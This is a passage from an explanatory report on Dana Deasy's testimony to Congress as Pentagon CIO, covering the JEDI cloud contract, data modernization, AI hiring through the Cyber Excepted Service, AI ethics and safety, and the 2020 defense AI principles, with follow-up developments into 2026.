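JEDI never became the foundation Deasy had described. Amazon challenged the award, and a federal judge stopped work on the contract in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled it in July 2021, six months after Deasy left, and said its needs had changed. In December 2022, the department awarded a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), with a combined ceiling of $9 billion. It chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rather than a single provider, the approach Conaway had argued against.

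In April 2020, after looking into the award, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the evidence showed no pressure on the officials who chose Microsoft, which supports what Deasy told King. But the inspector general could not settle the matter completely, because a White House claim of privilege had kept some witnesses from answering questions about their contacts with the White House.

AI projects went ahead regardless. The JAIC's form-checking tool and its first helicopter results both came before the JEDI award. While JEDI was held up in court, the center turned to Cloud One, an Air Force cloud service. Deasy was right that the JAIC needed a cloud, but it didn't have to be JEDI. He was also right when he warned Waltz that the services would build their own environments, though in this case one of those environments kept the JAIC's work moving.

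The Pentagon also combined some of its data without JEDI. Hershman told senators in October 2019 that her data team and the comptroller's staff had built a tool called Advana to collect information from the department's financial audit. Advana later became a data platform for the whole department.

Deasy's diagnosis of the data problem has held up better than his plan for JEDI. RAND's study found that some necessary data did not exist, and that people often could not trace, understand, obtain or combine the rest. The department's first full audit had found related weaknesses. After the February hearing, Representative Anthony Brown quoted a report on the audit that described "systemic shortfalls" in the cybersecurity measures protecting the department's data. Deasy replied in writing that the department was prioritizing control over who could get into its systems.

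### Data and old systems in 2026

In March 2026, both committees questioned Kirsten Davies, the current CIO of what the administration now calls the Department of War. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's March 24 hearing, Rounds described a technical debt problem "of historic proportions" (*Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations of Department of Defense Networks*, 2026). Technical debt is the cost that builds up when an organization puts off replacing old systems. Rounds said the Pentagon had for years cut its IT budgets to pay for more immediate needs. He also complained that developers could now produce software in minutes, hours or days, but buying and approving it still took far longer.

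Deasy wrote in 2019 that some of this debt was "now coming due." He attributed the debt to the department's long focus on counterterrorism, when it accepted risks that looked untenable against a major power.

In her prepared statement to the House subcommittee two days after the Senate hearing, *Information Technology Posture of the Department of War*, Davies (2026) promised clear frameworks for organizing data and common standards for software. She wrote that the department would modernize or retire its old applications, and that work on its business systems would help it achieve a clean audit. It was also planning JWCC Next, a successor to its cloud contract, to give commands simpler access to cloud providers and a catalog of other companies' cloud-based tools. She didn't say how many old applications remained or how much data the department had made usable for AI.

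Bacon, who had asked Deasy about slow buying in 2018, chaired the House hearing. According to a summary by Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that covers technology hearings, Davies told him that outdated systems significantly increased cyber risk and required costly workarounds. When Representative Brad Finstad asked what was stopping the department from replacing them, Davies said the barriers were technical and cultural, and named resistance to change and aversion to risk as key obstacles. She also said the process for approving software, which Deasy had wanted to speed up in 2019, was still too slow and fragmented.

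## What did he say about AI staff, ethics and safety?

Deasy told Congress a lot about the AI staff he needed and how he planned to find them. He said much less about ethics and safety, mostly in writing. Members pressed him on hiring at both House hearings. The only direct questions about ethics were written ones from the Senate.

### Thirty people and a shortfall of thousands

In December 2018, Representative Jody Hice, a Georgia Republican, asked how the Pentagon would recruit data engineers and scientists in the near term. Deasy told the House Armed Services Committee that the JAIC had about 30 civilian and military people, ten of whom had recently come from the services. He planned to pair those ten with experienced data scientists, whom he called "been there, done it" people, and later send them back to their services to pass on what they had learned. He was looking for the data scientists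 through contacts in companies, universities and think tanks.

The plan let a small center train people for the whole department, but the JAIC would keep losing people once they became useful. Deasy also wanted small sites next to universities, linked to a main office in the Washington area. He told Representative Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington State, that he was already choosing the locations.

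In his December prepared statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Deasy said the Pentagon was short of skills in data engineering, data science, machine learning and product management. Product managers decide what software has to do for its users and what to build next. The JAIC needed them partly because so much of its work came from outside. At his nomination hearing in October 2019, Deasy told the Senate Armed Services Committee that six or seven companies, from established firms to small startups, might help develop a single AI product.

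After the December hearing, Larsen asked in writing how well military recruits could work with AI and what schools and community colleges should teach them. Deasy replied that the existing workforce and the recruitment pipeline were "a critical shortfall for DOD." He estimated that the department should develop several thousand people with AI skills, such as data scientists and coders. He based the estimate on industry benchmarks and wrote that ways of measuring the shortfall were "still emerging." He gave no cost or date for reaching the target.

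Deasy recommended classes in computational thinking from middle school on, more online teaching material, national guidelines for AI education, and partnerships to bring defense problems into classrooms. For the military, he proposed a career track for computer scientists, with scholarships and bonuses, and more exchanges with AI companies. The school proposals answered Larsen's question, but they would take years to produce recruits, and the Pentagon does not run schools nationwide. It could create the career track much sooner.

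Deasy gave two explanations for the Pentagon's trouble in attracting people. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers in October 2019 that many people found the pay, benefits and working conditions at private companies more attractive. In spoken testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in February 2019, he put more weight on people's lack of awareness of government work, saying that most cyber specialists "never come across government in their career."

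Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Deasy in February what the Pentagon could offer such people after the recent government shutdown. "It is clearly the mission," he said. He described a yearly cyber competition whose winning university team spends a day at the Pentagon, and said the students always left amazed by the work. But students who enter a Pentagon contest are probably more interested in the work than most students are. Trahan also asked whether a shutdown would affect the new hires, and Deasy said he would have to find out.

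### The Cyber Excepted Service

In December 2018, Deasy said the JAIC might need something similar to the Cyber Excepted Service so that it could recruit faster, pay differently and bring people on board more easily. Congress authorized that service in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 to help the Pentagon compete for technical staff. It lets the department hire and pay cyber staff outside the usual civil service rules. The CIO led the work of setting it up.

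Langevin said that by February 2019 the Pentagon had introduced the system only at Cyber Command, at the headquarters that defends the military's networks, and among the CIO's own cybersecurity staff. He understood that fewer than five people in Deasy's office were working on it, and that this was delaying the new hiring powers everywhere else. He asked why there were not more people working on it.

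Deasy replied that the issue was whether the people in his office had the right competencies, since this was a new way of doing business. "This isn't a case of the volume of people," he said. He added that the services and the Pentagon's personnel office needed to train their own people faster. Then he invited Brig. Gen. Dennis Crall, the deputy principal cyber adviser, to comment.

Crall undercut Deasy by saying that he did need more people inside the building and was preparing a request that would soon reach Deasy. He also blamed slow security clearances, because applicants could lose interest while they waited. Later in the hearing, he explained that the first phase of the rollout had covered fewer than 500 jobs so that the department could make sure it knew what it was doing, and that the next would involve thousands. The department had planned on five or six full-time staff for the rollout.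 Crall thought the number should be closer to ten, though he admitted that his evidence was "a bit sketchy." Langevin called that number "eminently doable."

Deasy had a point about the services, since extra staff in his office could not have converted the Army's jobs for it. But he had reason to take the complaint about headcount seriously. He reported in his October written answers that employees surveyed in his own office in late 2018 felt "under-resourced with government personnel."

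In the same document, senators asked what had held the Cyber Excepted Service back. Deasy's answer, eight months after the hearing, largely conceded Langevin's complaint. He wrote that the department had "struggled to put appropriate focus and priority" on the program and had not built parts of it that the services needed. He had since added resources to his team. The Navy and Marine Corps had converted their cyber components, and the Air Force had promised to finish by the end of 2020. The first groups in line totaled about 15,000 eligible people, out of roughly 52,000 civilians in the occupations he oversaw. The 2020 budget request included another $7 million to address the shortage of cyber staff.

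At the end of the February hearing, Deasy also asked Congress to help him extend "the goodness of CES" beyond cyber jobs to other technologies. He said the department was already using these authorities in its approach to AI and would clearly need them for data scientists. Lisa Hershman, the acting chief management officer, had just said that no position description for a data scientist existed anywhere in government and that she was struggling to fill fewer than ten posts.

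In October, senators asked Deasy what further authority he needed to recruit and keep people in the Cyber Excepted Service. He wrote that he needed none for now. The remaining work was to define pay incentives, retention incentives and training. He did not repeat his February request, but that request was about other kinds of jobs, so the two positions are consistent.

### What later reviews found

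Later reviews supported Deasy's view that the Pentagon was short of AI talent. RAND's study for the JAIC found that the department had no clear mechanisms for growing, tracking and cultivating AI talent. In its *Final Report* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called the talent shortage the government's most conspicuous AI deficit.

His estimate of several thousand specialists is harder to check. In December 2023, GAO reported that the department had not yet fully defined its AI workforce or identified who belonged to it. Without that information, officials could not reliably say how many specialists they had or how many more they needed. Deasy had written five years earlier that the methods for measuring the shortfall were still emerging.

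### Ethics on paper and aloud

In his December 2018 prepared statement, Deasy wrote that the JAIC was working closely with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, on AI principles for defense. He presented this as evidence of the department's focus on ethics, humanitarian concerns and "both short-term and long-term AI safety." He did not define either kind of safety. Researchers often use short-term safety to mean the reliability of systems already in use, and long-term safety to mean control over much more capable future systems.

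He also promised international cooperation on the safe and ethical use of AI and wrote that the technology would "empower, not replace, those who serve." Later in the statement, he called for an organization "comfortable deriving advantage from risk." He meant that the Pentagon should experiment more, but he did not say which risks would be unacceptable in a military AI system.

Deasy did not bring up ethics in his spoken opening that day or in his answers. In February, he mentioned it in part of one sentence, citing the department's commitment to lead on military ethics and AI safety. He said slightly more in his prepared statement to the House Armed Services Committee that month, where the last of the AI strategy's four main points was to be "a global leader in the safe lawful and ethical use" of AI. He did not explain in either place what leading would involve.

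House members did not ask Deasy to discuss AI ethics. In December, Langevin mentioned ethics only when he listed the new commission's tasks, and Larsen recommended a think tank report that discussed trust in AI.

### Porter's account of how AI fails

Lisa Porter raised the technical safety concerns at the December hearing. She said people could fool AI systems quite easily, as the Berkeley team had done with tape on a stop sign. She said the Pentagon had to get much better at preventing this before it relied on AI for high-stakes uses. She also called current systems "fragile and brittle" because they often fail on data that differs from their training data.

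Another problem was that AI systems "cannot explain what they do, making them hard to trust." If software labels a truck in a drone image as a missile launcher, for example, an analyst may be unable to tell whether the label came from the truck's shape or from something irrelevant in the background. DARPA's Explainable AI program was trying to make models easier to understand without reducing their performance.

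Porter thought companies would solve some of these problems for their own reasons. A service that recommends the wrong films loses customers, so its owner has to make the algorithm more robust. But she warned that a system tuned for commercial use might not work well for the military, and that the Pentagon needed to measure performance on each specific task. The JAIC would find out where products failed and work out the right measures for each use.

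Deasy described the JAIC's trials mainly as a way to move faster. Trials can also make systems safer, but only if testers look for dangerous failures as well as poor performance. Deasy did not say what the JAIC would test for.

He also showed more interest in using AI for defense than in protecting AI systems from attack. When Hice asked how the Pentagon would protect its AI program from hackers and Chinese espionage, Deasy talked about using AI to spot unusual activity on military networks. This would help catch an intruder copying files, but it would not stop someone from fooling a model with a doctored image, which requires no network access.

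### Workers who refused military contracts

In February, Representative Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, brought up several employees of a Pentagon contractor who did not want to go forward with a contract because it was for the Defense Department. He worried that a small group of employees could cause real trouble because few companies were good at this kind of technology. He thought their view of the department was wrong, and pointed out that it had gone to Africa to help during disease outbreaks. His time was nearly up, and he did not ask a question, nor did Deasy respond.

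Scott did not name the company. Days earlier, Microsoft employees had published a letter opposing an Army contract for augmented-reality headsets. In 2018, Google had decided not to renew its work on Project Maven after thousands of employees protested.

Senator Dan Sullivan was more relaxed about refusals. When he asked about Google and China in October, he said companies were free to turn down the Pentagon.

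Nobody in either exchange discussed why the workers objected. The Google and Microsoft employees did not want to help build technology for war, and the department's record in disease outbreaks does not address that objection. Deasy had a practical reason to address it, because he was relying on commercial companies for much of the Pentagon's AI. Explaining clearly what the department would and would not do with the employees' work might have persuaded some of them.

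### What the Senate asked

The Senate committee's advance policy questions for Deasy in October 2019 included eight on AI, two of them about ethics and safety. In one, the committee asked what structures, processes and policies would ensure the ethical and safe use of AI in warfighting.

In his written answer, Deasy mostly cited the Pentagon's existing experience in testing new equipment, its training and exercises, and its culture of "legal, responsible, and disciplined use" of its capabilities. He wrote that the JAIC was working with the services and the intelligence community on policies to ensure that the department rigorously validated all the AI it developed. The JAIC would also collect and share lessons from systems in use. Asked separately about international norms, he wrote that the department was promoting safe and ethical AI among its allies and that the JAIC had joined national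 and international standards bodies.

Existing test procedures are a sensible place to start, but they fit poorly with the continuous updates Deasy wanted for AI systems. An update can change how a model behaves, so testers may have to repeat some of their work each time. Deasy did not explain how the department would manage this or mention the weaknesses Porter had described ten months earlier.

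The biggest gap was autonomy in weapons. Senators listed autonomy among ten priority technologies, but in their written questions they did not ask how much control people should keep over weapons that can select and attack targets. Deasy did not raise the issue either, although a department directive on autonomy in weapons had been in place since 2012.

At the nomination hearing on October 29, no senator asked aloud about AI ethics, autonomy or the testing of AI systems. Their spoken AI questions were about China, companies outside Silicon Valley, and Google. In its written questions, the committee had asked Deasy more about ethics than the House had, but nobody followed up on his general answers.

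### The principles of 2020

The work with the Defense Innovation Board did produce results. The board approved its recommendations on October 31, 2019, two days after the nomination hearing, and Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted a version of them on February 24, 2020. He set out five principles for the department's AI:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what AI systems do.
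- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and can audit its data sources, design and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

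These principles are much more specific than anything Deasy had told Congress. They cover several of Porter's concerns, including outputs that nobody can explain (through traceability) and brittle models (through testing for defined uses). But they leave important decisions open, such as whether "appropriate" judgment means that a person approves every strike or only that a commander approves the system before a mission.

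Esper made the JAIC responsible for coordinating how the department put the principles into practice. In January 2023, the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapons and required the use of AI in those weapons to be consistent with the principles.

In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. He did not repeal the five principles, but he rejected what he called "utopian idealism" about responsible AI and told officials to write "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This standard is lower than the one Esper adopted, which also covers bias, documentation, testing and the ability to switch a system off.
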